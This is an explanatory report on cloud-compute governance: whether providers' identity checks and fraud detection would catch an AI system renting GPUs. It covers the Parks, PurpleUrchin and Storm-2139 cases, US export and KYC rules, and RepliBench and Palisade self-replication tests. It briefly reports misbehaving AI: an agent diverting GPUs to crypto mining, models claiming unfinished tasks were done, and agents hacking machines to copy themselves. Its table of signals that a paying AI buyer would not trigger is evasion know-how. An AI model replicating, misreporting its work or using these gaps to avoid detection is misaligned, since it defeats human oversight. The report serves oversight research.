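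Both could be partly right. AWS and Google already collect a customer's name, address and payment details at sign-up, and online services routinely record users' internet addresses. But the proposal also covers "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who has substantial control over a customer or owns at least 25% of it. If the example company's two founders own 60% and 30% and an investor owns 10%, the provider would have to identify both founders, and the investor only if that person had substantial control. The published sign-up steps don't include identifying owners. The proposal would also require customers to report later changes of ownership.

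### The cost of checking small customers

The main argument against more checks is that they don't cost less for smaller orders. Suppose reviewing a company's ownership costs a provider $100 in staff time. That is about 0.02% of what the example company would pay AWS for a month of 104 H100s, but it could be more than the developer of the Korean speech model spends in a month. The provider would have to absorb the cost, pass it on or turn such small customers away.

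Some customers would also have trouble producing the documents. A student has no company to register, and a startup may want to test its idea before forming one. Waiting a few days for approval matters little for a year-long contract but may rule out a weekend project. The checks would also be harder on small providers, which have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of building a checking system.

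Automated checks weaken this argument. Software that compares an identity document with a photograph typically costs a few dollars or less per customer and takes minutes. It is less useful for companies, whose owners may be other companies or may live in countries without public ownership records. A person still has to review those cases.

Providers could also limit the more expensive checks to customers who spend above a certain amount. One H100 node running continuously costs about $17,000 a month at $3 per H100-hour, more than 120 times the most the Korean speech developer expected to spend. A threshold of a few thousand dollars a month would exempt most students and hobbyists but still cover anyone renting a full node continuously. It would miss a buyer that needed only one or two GPUs for a small model.

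## How well do cloud providers detect fraud and illicit use?

Cloud providers catch many customers who don't pay and many intruders in other people's accounts. There is almost no public evidence on how often they catch a customer who pays on time and runs ordinary-looking AI work, as a successful unauthorized buyer probably would. In the best-documented cases, the warning signs were mostly unpaid bills, cryptocurrency mining or harmful content, and nobody knows how many similar cases have gone unnoticed.

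### Fraudulent accounts, hijacked accounts and forbidden work

Account fraud means opening an account under false pretenses, for example with an invented company or a stolen card. Hijacking means taking over a real customer's account, which leaves that customer with the bill. Forbidden use means that a real customer pays for the machines but uses them in ways the provider's terms prohibit, such as attacking other computers.

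An unauthorized buyer who invents an identity commits account fraud. If a real person opens the account in their own name and lets an AI system use it, that is at most a forbidden use. It might not break the provider's rules at all, because many customers rent a node to run an open-weight model. The purchase may be unauthorized only because someone stole the weights or because the agent's operator never approved the rental, and the provider normally doesn't see either fact.

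Most published data concern hijacking. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* covers the second half of 2025 and describes attacks on software that customers run on Google's machines. Attackers got in through flaws in other companies' software in 44.5% of cases, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026). Six months earlier, they had most often exploited weak or missing passwords and keys, which accounted for 47.1% of incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons*.

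Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report, published on October 1, 2026, covers the year to June. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), attackers got in through phishing in 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's response team investigated, up from 7% a year earlier. They exploited flaws in internet-facing applications in another 24%, up from 15%.

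These numbers help customers protect their accounts, but they don't help much in judging how well a provider monitors the customers themselves. Many of the intruders also don't want compute. According to Clubic's *Microsoft prévient et alerte* (2026), 63% of the intrusions in Microsoft's report involved data theft. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a group it calls Storm-2949, which took over several employees' cloud identities and used them to copy files. However, Microsoft's summary of the 2026 report lists the theft of "AI serving capacity" among attackers' aims.

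The hijacking data would matter more if an AI system stole compute instead of buying it. A Microsoft speaker quoted in Infostart's *Erős jelszó?* (2026) said that intruders stay hidden in breached networks for longer every year.

### The Parks case

The closest match to a fraudulent buyer of compute is Charles O. Parks III, a cryptocurrency influencer from Nebraska. Between about January and August 2021, he obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two well-known cloud providers without paying, and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York.

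Parks registered many accounts under various personal and company names. He told one provider he was building an online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, but he had no such company or students. The providers gave him access to more computing power and, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), let him defer payment.

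Staff at both providers were in contact with Parks, which should make fraud harder. While the scheme was still running, they noticed something was wrong and asked him about "questionable data usage" and his growing unpaid balances, but he deflected the questions. The prosecutors don't explain how long the providers waited before asking or what finally ended the scheme. At least in this case, the providers seem to have noticed the warning signs but not responded to them well enough.

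The prosecution took much longer. Police arrested Parks in April 2024, about 32 months after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December and was sentenced in August 2025 to one year and one day. A prosecution may deter other people, but it comes far too late to stop a running copy of a model, so the provider has to do that by closing the account.

At $3 per H100-hour, $3.5 million would rent about 25 nodes for eight months. Those nodes could run roughly 275 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 11 copies per node, or 1,425 at the more optimistic estimate of 57. Parks obtained his machines before the H100 existed, and providers may have tightened their credit rules since. Still, one person with a plausible story obtained compute on the scale that a small population of AI copies would need.

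### PurpleUrchin and the free accounts

The PurpleUrchin campaign, which researchers exposed in 2022, relied on a very large number of small accounts. Its operators signed up for services that give software developers a little free computing and used it to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Sysdig published a first count that October. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, lists 300 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy. TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* gives just over 30 for GitHub, so one of the two figures probably has a misplaced zero.

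Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found a much larger operation. According to Computer Weekly, the group had been active since 2019 and had created more than 130,000 accounts using stolen or fake credit cards. It also used paid services until the credit ran out and left the bills unpaid, some of them close to $200 per account.

Sysdig's first count therefore covered about one account in 40. This comparison is rough because the later total covers a longer period and partly different services, and some of those accounts may have been created after the first count. Activity peaked in November 2022, a month after Sysdig published its findings, so exposure did not immediately stop the campaign.

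The services used in the PurpleUrchin campaign offered small amounts of ordinary computing. A similar campaign would have more trouble getting data-center GPUs from a hyperscaler, where new accounts often start with a GPU quota of zero. PurpleUrchin is therefore better evidence of how many false accounts a group can create than of how much AI hardware it could obtain with them.

### Storm-2139 and stolen AI access

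Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that used customers' keys to sell access to other companies' AI services. A key is a long password that a program uses to identify the account to charge. The network's members collected the keys from public websites, where the owners had exposed them by mistake. The buyers wanted to make sexual images of celebrities and other prohibited content, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*.

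Microsoft discovered the group in late July 2024 through the illicit content it was generating with customers' keys, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December and obtained a court order to seize a website the group depended on. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, suspected members began sending Microsoft's lawyers information about each other. One anonymous tip claimed that a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users, which Microsoft has not confirmed. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

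Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, but it also describes three "newly discovered" users, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft evidently identified them after it had begun investigating the network. If they had obtained unauthorized access outside that network, their use alone might never have attracted attention. Three users are a very small sample, and the complaint doesn't explain exactly how Microsoft found them.

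The case also differs from GPU rental because Microsoft ran the AI models itself and could check the requests and images. On a rented node, the customer runs the model, and the provider normally doesn't read its inputs or outputs.

| Case | Offense | Size | Duration | What drew attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | Account fraud | More than $3.5 million of computing | About eight months in 2021 | Unusual data use and unpaid bills |
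| PurpleUrchin | Account fraud | More than 130,000 accounts | From 2019 to at least November 2022 | Outside researchers found the mining |
| Storm-2139 | Hijacking | Thousands of harmful images | Start unknown; Microsoft noticed in July 2024 and sued in December | Prohibited content made with customers' keys |

Public cases of forbidden use on a legitimate account are rarer. The closest example is Alibaba's ROME agent. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that security alerts first revealed that the agent was diverting GPUs to cryptocurrency mining.

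### Which signals do providers use?

Billing data is the simplest signal of misuse, and every provider has it. A failed payment or a growing unpaid balance threatens the provider's income, so staff have a strong reason to act. A sudden jump in spending can also mean that an intruder has taken over an account.

Network traffic can reveal attacks. A provider can see how much data a machine sends and where, even if the data is encrypted. A machine that contacts thousands of unrelated computers in a minute is probably scanning them for weaknesses, and one that connects to a known criminal server may be under someone else's control.

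Mining programs are relatively easy to recognize because many miners run the same few programs and connect to mining pools, services that share out the work and the rewards. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents investigate hacked servers, includes a scenario in which an intruder guesses a password and installs a mining program. The agent receives five alerts, including one for the program itself and one for its outgoing connection.

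Providers can learn of abuse through outside complaints. A customer whose account was hijacked may dispute a bill, a cardholder may report a stolen card, and the victim of an attack may trace it to the provider's machines. Outside researchers such as Sysdig also find abuse that providers have missed.

Security teams also combine these signals. Microsoft argues in its 2026 summary that comparing data from devices, identities, email and networks can reveal attacks that can't be seen in any one of them. The company analyzes more than 165 trillion security signals a day, according to Infostart. Combining weak signals helps, but it can't replace signals that an account never produces.

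### What would a paying buyer reveal?

Mining frauds usually involve unpaid bills because mining on rented computers typically earns less than the rent. Parks mined less than 30 cents of cryptocurrency for every dollar of computing he used. Sysdig estimated that PurpleUrchin would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137, according to The Stack. An unauthorized AI system whose copies earn more than their rent doesn't have this reason to avoid paying. If the copies earn less, the system eventually runs out of money and the provider closes the account for nonpayment.

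The table compares the usual signals with what a provider would see from a buyer that pays for a node and runs a language model on it.

| Signal | Usual cause | Paying buyer running inference |
|---|---|---|
| Billing anomaly | Failed payment, unpaid balance or sudden spending | Mostly absent while payments succeed |
| Network traffic | Attacks or contact with known criminal servers | Absent unless the copies attack other systems |
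| Mining pattern | A mining program or a connection to a pool | Absent |
| Complaint | A victim reports fraud, spam or an attack | Absent unless the copies harm someone who reports it |
| Prohibited content | Checks on requests to the provider's own AI service | Absent, because the customer runs the model |

Whether a provider detects the copies therefore depends heavily on how they earn their money. If they send fraudulent messages or break into computers, some of their victims will complain, but honest programming work for satisfied clients may produce no complaints. The provider would then see busy GPUs and steady text-sized traffic, just as it would from a startup that sells an AI assistant.

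The details of an account with a false identity may also not match, but this weakness is shrinking. According to Microsoft's 2026 report, as quoted by Help Net Security, impostors could once be spotted by poor forgeries, unnatural writing, an accent in interviews or a thin online history, and "AI fixes all four simultaneously". Microsoft has an interest in selling defenses against such impostors, and its report was describing identity fraud in general, including by job applicants. But even in 2021, before these tools were widely available, Parks deceived two providers, one of them with a made-up training company.

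A provider could look for weaker signs, such as an account that seems to be run by software around the clock. Many honest customers automate their accounts, so this sign would mostly produce false alarms. For example, a provider might have one million accounts, ten of which belong to unauthorized buyers. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to examine more than 100 accounts for each real case, and some real cases would still look innocent after review. Monitoring what customers run, as some proposals recommend, might reduce the false alarms but would intrude on customers' privacy.

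### Why no detection rate follows

A detection rate is the number of offenders caught divided by the total number of offenders. Providers know how many they catch and sometimes publish the figure, but nobody knows the total. If a provider closes 1,000 accounts for fraud in a year, it has caught 91% of the fraudulent accounts if there were 1,100 and 10% if there were 10,000.

Microsoft's published counts are large, but they are weak evidence of how well it detects fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Thwarts $4bn in Fraud Attempts* reports that in the year to April 2025, the company stopped $4 billion of attempted fraud, rejected 49,000 fraudulent applications to become a business partner and blocked about 1.6 million automated sign-ups an hour. That rate comes to about 14 billion sign-ups a year. This total covers much more than cloud accounts, and it isn't a count of offenders, because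 one program may try thousands of times.

Many fake accounts also got through. Microsoft says a single group, Storm-1152, had 750 million fake Microsoft accounts before the company disrupted it. Microsoft blocks about as many sign-ups every 20 days. The two figures come from different periods and count different things, so dividing one by the other would not give a detection rate.

Even fewer cases become public. Steven Masada, who runs Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, said on a podcast by Microsoft (2025) that the unit has about 30 staff, including lawyers and analysts. The whole company employs more than 34,000 security engineers, according to Tech Edition (2025). A provider can close a suspicious account in minutes without telling anyone, while a lawsuit takes months and makes sense only for a large or important case. Court records may therefore omit most of the offenders that providers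 catch, as well as those who are never caught.

The record also overrepresents the offenses that are easiest to notice, such as unpaid bills, mining and prohibited images, so it doesn't establish that most illicit customers fail to pay. Many paying offenders may go undetected, but there would also be a lack of detected cases if no such offenders existed.

### How could a provider measure what it misses?

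Statisticians have a method for estimating hidden populations, known as capture-recapture. Two teams search the same accounts independently. If one team finds 200 fraudulent accounts, the other finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The first team found 30 of the second team's 150 accounts, so it seems to catch about 20% of offenders. This estimate is reliable only if both teams have a similar chance of finding every kind of offender. If both rely on unpaid bills, neither will find offenders who pay, and the estimate will leave them out.

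A provider could estimate its detection rate by hiring testers to open accounts for invented companies and recording how many its staff stop. It would know how many accounts the testers tried to open, but real offenders may behave differently from testers.

Random audits are the most direct way to estimate how many unauthorized buyers a provider has missed. If a provider carefully examines 1,000 random accounts and finds no unauthorized buyers, it can be about 95% confident that they hold fewer than 0.3% of its accounts. For a provider with a million accounts, that could still be almost 3,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten such buyers, it would have to audit about 260,000 accounts, which would cost $26 million at $100 each.

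Auditing only the customers who rent whole GPU nodes would be much cheaper. If there were 20,000 of them and ten were unauthorized, about 5,200 audits would give the same chance, at a cost of $520,000. The auditors would also have to recognize an unauthorized buyer, and they may find little evidence if the account belongs to a real company and pays its bills.

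## What must cloud providers know about their customers?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, no general law requires a cloud provider to verify a customer's identity before renting out a GPU. Sanctions laws forbid providers to serve listed people and companies. Since November 19, 2026, a US export rule has also required chip suppliers to find out whether data centers abroad rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The US government has considered broader identity checks since 2021 but has not brought any into force. China requires cloud customers to give their real names.

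### The 2021 order and its unfinished rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The aim was to stop hackers abroad from anonymously renting American servers and using them for attacks. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the department to also require providers to report foreign customers who trained very large AI models.

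In January 2024, the department proposed one rule to carry out both orders. A US provider would have to:

- collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and internet addresses, identify the beneficial owners, and verify the customer's identity;
- keep these records for two years after the account closes;
- make sure that foreign resellers of its services do the same, and stop working with any that don't;
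- describe its checks to the department and certify them every year;
- report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's purchase could lead to a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

The identity checks would apply to foreign accounts of any size, but the training reports would cover only very large runs. Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 69 million H100-hours and cost $208 million at $3 per hour. The department could exempt providers from the identity checks if they had good programs for deterring abuse. It could also bar particular foreign customers, or customers from particular countries, from holding accounts.

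The department appears never to have issued a final version. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the reseller duties. Trump's 2021 order still stands, so the department could finish the core identity rules without new legislation.

Congress has considered two other approaches. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use of restricted chips much as it controls their export. The bill lapses if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The Cloud Security Act, from June 2026, would allow providers to report without requiring them to.

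California came closer to adopting a rule that covered American customers. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of very large clusters to record a customer's identity and business purpose whenever the customer rented enough compute to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Operators would also have needed the ability to shut such a customer down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the AI safety law he signed a year later left these duties out.

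### When does the November 2026 rule require a license?

The rule now in force comes from export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but many of these companies rented the same chips in Southeast Asia. The new rule targets these rentals. BIS (2026) announced that it was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual arrangement.

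A supplier needs a license to export covered chips or servers if it knows they are going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The same requirement applies to anyone who later ships the hardware to another country or transfers it within a foreign one.

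Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. An article in the National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold into hardware:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
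|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is low compared with earlier rules. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in 2025 and has now formally withdrawn, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. BIS guidance from May 2025 focused suppliers on data centers above 10 megawatts, while 758 H100s need only about one megawatt.

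The threshold limits training much more consistently than inference. A company with 757 H100s, just below the threshold, could perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, half of GPT-4's training compute. But TPP measures arithmetic and not memory, which limits how many copies of a model a chip can run. At the rates in NVIDIA's published tests, 757 H200s would run about 1,060 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, while three racks of GB300s, totaling 11.7 million TPP, would run about 12,400 copies.

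The rule applies only to data centers outside the United States. Chips installed in Virginia have not left the country, so there is no export for BIS to license, no matter who rents them.

### Linked sites and indirect customers

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole through a physical or digital link. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites in Japan. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the supplier needs a license to send them more chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies this way of counting as one of the main issues on which the industry should comment to BIS.

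The rule still applies if a Chinese company rents through an intermediary. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also covers customers from other countries who use the computing to train models for a restricted company or to supply models to one. A data center may therefore have to find out what a customer is building and for whom, which is much harder than checking where the customer is headquartered.

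The one exception lets a data center serve restricted companies without a license. The companies must use the computing only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify.

### What suppliers and data centers have to record

Although the rule concerns cloud customers, BIS checks them mainly through the companies that sell the hardware. A server maker must obtain information about how the foreign data center checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

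"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

A data center that has no Chinese customers when it buys its servers needs its own license if it later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, even if it had no part in importing the hardware. According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), suppliers who ship without a license must tell the recipient about this requirement. Suppliers are also supposed to keep records of the data center's checks.

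Law firms describe the covered customers slightly differently. Most focus on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day also includes companies that are merely located in a restricted country, or are owned or controlled by people there. This difference could determine whether a startup in Singapore with Chinese founders counts toward the threshold, and BIS may have to clarify who is covered.

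Nvidia had introduced its own limit earlier in November. It told data center operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Because this limit is a percentage, larger data centers can rent more chips to Chinese companies. A data center with 10,000 H100s could rent them 4,900, more than six times what the BIS threshold allows without a license.

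The rule separately requires a license for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. It exempts recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the product, the quantity and the TPP. It could show BIS in fair detail where American companies' chips are in those countries, but not who rents them.

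### The 90-day provision

Some data centers were already renting large amounts of computing to restricted companies when the rule took effect. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that all the requirements start after 90 days, but the law firms that give a publication date for the rule agree that it took effect on November 19, 2026.

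Operators may find this provision hard to follow. It applies to data centers that provide "significant" computing power, which the rule doesn't specifically define, although BIS seems to mean more than 12 million TPP. A license normally permits something that would otherwise be illegal, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition such a license would lift.

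Data centers that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions", according to language quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS can't remove servers from a building in another country, but it can make it harder for the operator to buy more. That threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every year or two, but much weaker for one that plans to run its existing hardware until it wears out.

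### Does BIS have the authority?

According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised companies in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. It reasoned that the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. BIS then supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule.

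BIS answers this objection in the rule. It controls the chips, and it treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer of the chips within a foreign country, which the law already allows it to regulate. This argument seems strongest when a supplier ships a new server knowing who will use it. It is weaker when an operator accepts a new customer for servers it has owned for years, since only computing time changes hands.

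BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this always included exports to a data center outside China if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the data center's computing power. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data center's 1,000 H100s has access to only 9.5 million TPP, so the new threshold doesn't apply, but under BIS's reading the older rule does. BIS wants companies that violated the rule to report themselves.

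Many companies had relied on BIS's earlier advice, and Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". A court might not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 law that authorizes export controls exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging regulations.

### The annual defense bill

Congress may soon provide a firmer legal basis. In July, Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and now also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Eastland reports that lawmakers have agreed to include it in the final defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act.

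Reports differ on how strict the bill would be. Lau and colleagues describe a November version with no end date, under which China could neither buy the most advanced chips nor use them remotely. Eastland describes a sales ban of at least 18 months. Congress has not passed the bill, and BIS is accepting comments on its own rule until January 19, 2027, so the details could still change.

The US measures cover different combinations of data centers and customers:

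| Measure | Data centers or providers | Customers | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rule proposed in 2024 | US providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign people and companies | Any account, with reports on very large training runs | Not final |
| SB 1047 (California) | Operators of very large clusters | Any | Enough compute for a 10²⁶-operation model | Vetoed in 2024 |
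| Remote Access Security Act | Any with chips under US export control | Foreign users | For the Commerce Department to decide | Passed by the House only |
| November 2026 rule | Outside the US | Companies based in China, Macau and other embargoed countries | More than 12 million TPP | In force |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Outside the US | Chinese AI companies | Remote access to the most advanced chips | Approved for the defense bill, which has not passed |

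An American company that rents one node from an American provider falls outside all of them. A French or Brazilian company that rents the same node in Virginia also falls outside them, unless the Commerce Department completes the 2024 rule or Congress gives the department wider powers.

### Rules in the EU, the UK and China

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations of training compute or the developer learns that it will. Renting that much H100 time would cost about $21 million, a tenth of the cost at Biden's threshold. The cloud company that rents out the GPUs has no duty to report the customer, so the Commission depends largely on developers to report themselves. EU cybersecurity law requires cloud providers to protect their services and report serious incidents, but not to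 verify who rents a machine.

The United Kingdom is similar. Its network security regulations require larger cloud providers to manage risks and report incidents. Its money-laundering regulations require banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers, but they don't cover cloud companies.

Sanctions come closest to a shared rule. Providers in the US, the EU and the UK may not do business with sanctioned people or companies, however small the order. In the US, a provider can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the customer was, so it has good reason to check customers' names against the official lists. This screening finds listed names but doesn't verify that customers are who they claim to be.

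China has the most direct rule. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires providers of server hosting and cloud services to obtain their customers' real identities, regardless of how much computing they rent. This ties each account to a legal person, as the 2024 US proposal would have done for foreign customers, but providers don't have to work out what a customer is training.

### Know-your-customer proposals for large users

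Researchers have mostly proposed checks only for customers who use a lot of compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrows the idea of know-your-customer checks from banking. Providers would verify the identity of customers who rent enough compute to develop a frontier model, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. The government would set the threshold with the industry and adjust it as technology changes. It would also need staff with the skills to run and enforce the scheme.

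Egan and Heim argue that controlling access to compute is more precise than controlling chip sales. A government can't easily recall a chip once it is sold, but a provider can limit how much compute a customer uses and suspend the account at any time. For example, a provider could let a foreign university rent 100 GPUs but not 10,000, while a ban on chip exports would affect both uses.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for providers. Besides keeping records, they would secure the models on their machines, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. For instance, a developer might tell a regulator that a model took 2×10²⁵ operations to train, and the provider could check this against how much computing the developer rented.

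### Can a provider monitor work without reading it?

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can work out the maximum amount of computing a job could have used from information they largely already have. This maximum depends on the number of chips, their speed and the rental time. A customer who rents 6,400 H100s for 90 days can perform at most 5×10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision, or 10²⁶ at 8-bit. The provider can calculate the maximum from the bill without looking at the customer's data.

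Network traffic can indicate whether a customer is training a model or running inference. Training produces regular bursts of traffic between GPUs but little traffic to the outside, while inference produces a continuous flow of requests and responses. The difference is becoming less clear because reinforcement learning, a form of training, consists mostly of inference, so a provider might not be able to tell whether a customer is improving a model or only using it.

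*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes much closer monitoring. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that these runs could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unmonitored stock. This could provide strong evidence about what a developer had trained, but it requires special chip software and regular inspections, whereas a provider can do the billing calculation today.

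*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how governments could check each other's compliance. Its approach combines security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that a failure in one wouldn't defeat the whole system. Much of this technology still has to be built and tested, and according to the study, it would need safeguards against abuse.

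### Privacy, cost and customers who go elsewhere

Even monitoring that never reads a customer's data can reveal business secrets. A rival may be able to work out from the timing and size of a training run when a new model is coming, and the largest cloud companies develop models that compete with their customers'. Storing customers' passports and ownership documents also makes a provider a more attractive target for thieves. Heim and colleagues try to protect business secrets by using only non-confidential information, but somebody still has to decide who at the provider may see the results and when the government can ask for them.

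A high threshold keeps review costs down. If only customers using more than 10²⁶ operations needed a full review, each would be spending about $208 million on compute, and even a $100,000 investigation would cost less than 0.1% of that. But this threshold would miss nearly everyone else, including a customer who rents one node for a year for about a thousandth of that amount. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also argues that training compute is an unreliable guide to risk, since better methods let smaller models do what once required much larger ones. A lower threshold would catch more of the relevant customers, but providers would again have to pay for checks on students and startups.

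Stricter US rules could also send customers abroad. A company that doesn't want to disclose its owners to an American provider could rent from a European one, and the US would lose the business and whatever it might have learned about the company. Egan and Heim therefore want the US to persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes. The November 2026 rule reduces this problem because it applies to the chips wherever they are, so a Chinese company gains little by moving from a data center in Malaysia to one in Norway if both use Nvidia hardware. It may gain more by switching to Chinese chips, which BIS can't control in the same way.

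## Would customer checks catch a buyer controlled by an AI?

Customer checks would probably stop some AI systems that tried to rent GPUs alone, but they would rarely expose one with a willing human helper. The checks identify who is responsible for an account, not who or what makes its decisions. In 2025 tests, AI models could navigate cloud providers' websites but failed completely at a simulated identity check. The researchers expected later models to do much better.

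### What models could do in RepliBench

The tests come from *RepliBench*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025. AISI divided autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or compute, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running outside human control. It wrote 20 families of tasks to measure them. AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

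In one family of tasks, the model has to open an Amazon Web Services account, including email and phone verification, and in another it has to pass a simple know-your-customer check. Where possible, AISI used simulated cloud providers, payment processors and other outside services instead of real ones.

AISI tested seven frontier models, with very uneven results:

| Part of the process | Result in 2025 |
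|---|---|
| Using cloud providers' websites and choosing a suitable machine | Strong |
| Making cryptocurrency payments | Strong |
| Persuading simulated people to give money | Some success |
| Passing the identity check | Complete failure |
| Obtaining weights despite realistic defenses | Weak |
| Setting up lasting copies from scratch | Weak |

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, or on nine if only the hardest versions count. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time scores about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). A real provider may block or investigate an applicant after one failure, so a model with a high score could still fail the provider's checks.

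The simulation scores could be too high or too low. Real providers have fraud staff, credit rules and a limited stock of GPUs, which make a purchase harder. But some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks they had never started, so the scores may understate what the models could do. AISI argues that a model probably has to be able to do all the tasks to replicate, but that this might not be enough in the real world.

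AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. Models were best at obtaining money and compute and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously.

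In a real attempt, a model has to pass every stage in sequence. With four independent stages and a 60% chance of passing each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The 60% figure also combines several tasks, so it doesn't show whether newer models can pass the identity check.

### Replication without a seller

In the best-known replication experiments of 2026, AI agents broke into other computers and installed working copies of a model, without buying anything. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the agents' success rate in these tests, run by the security lab Palisade Research, rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The target machines had weak defenses, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack.

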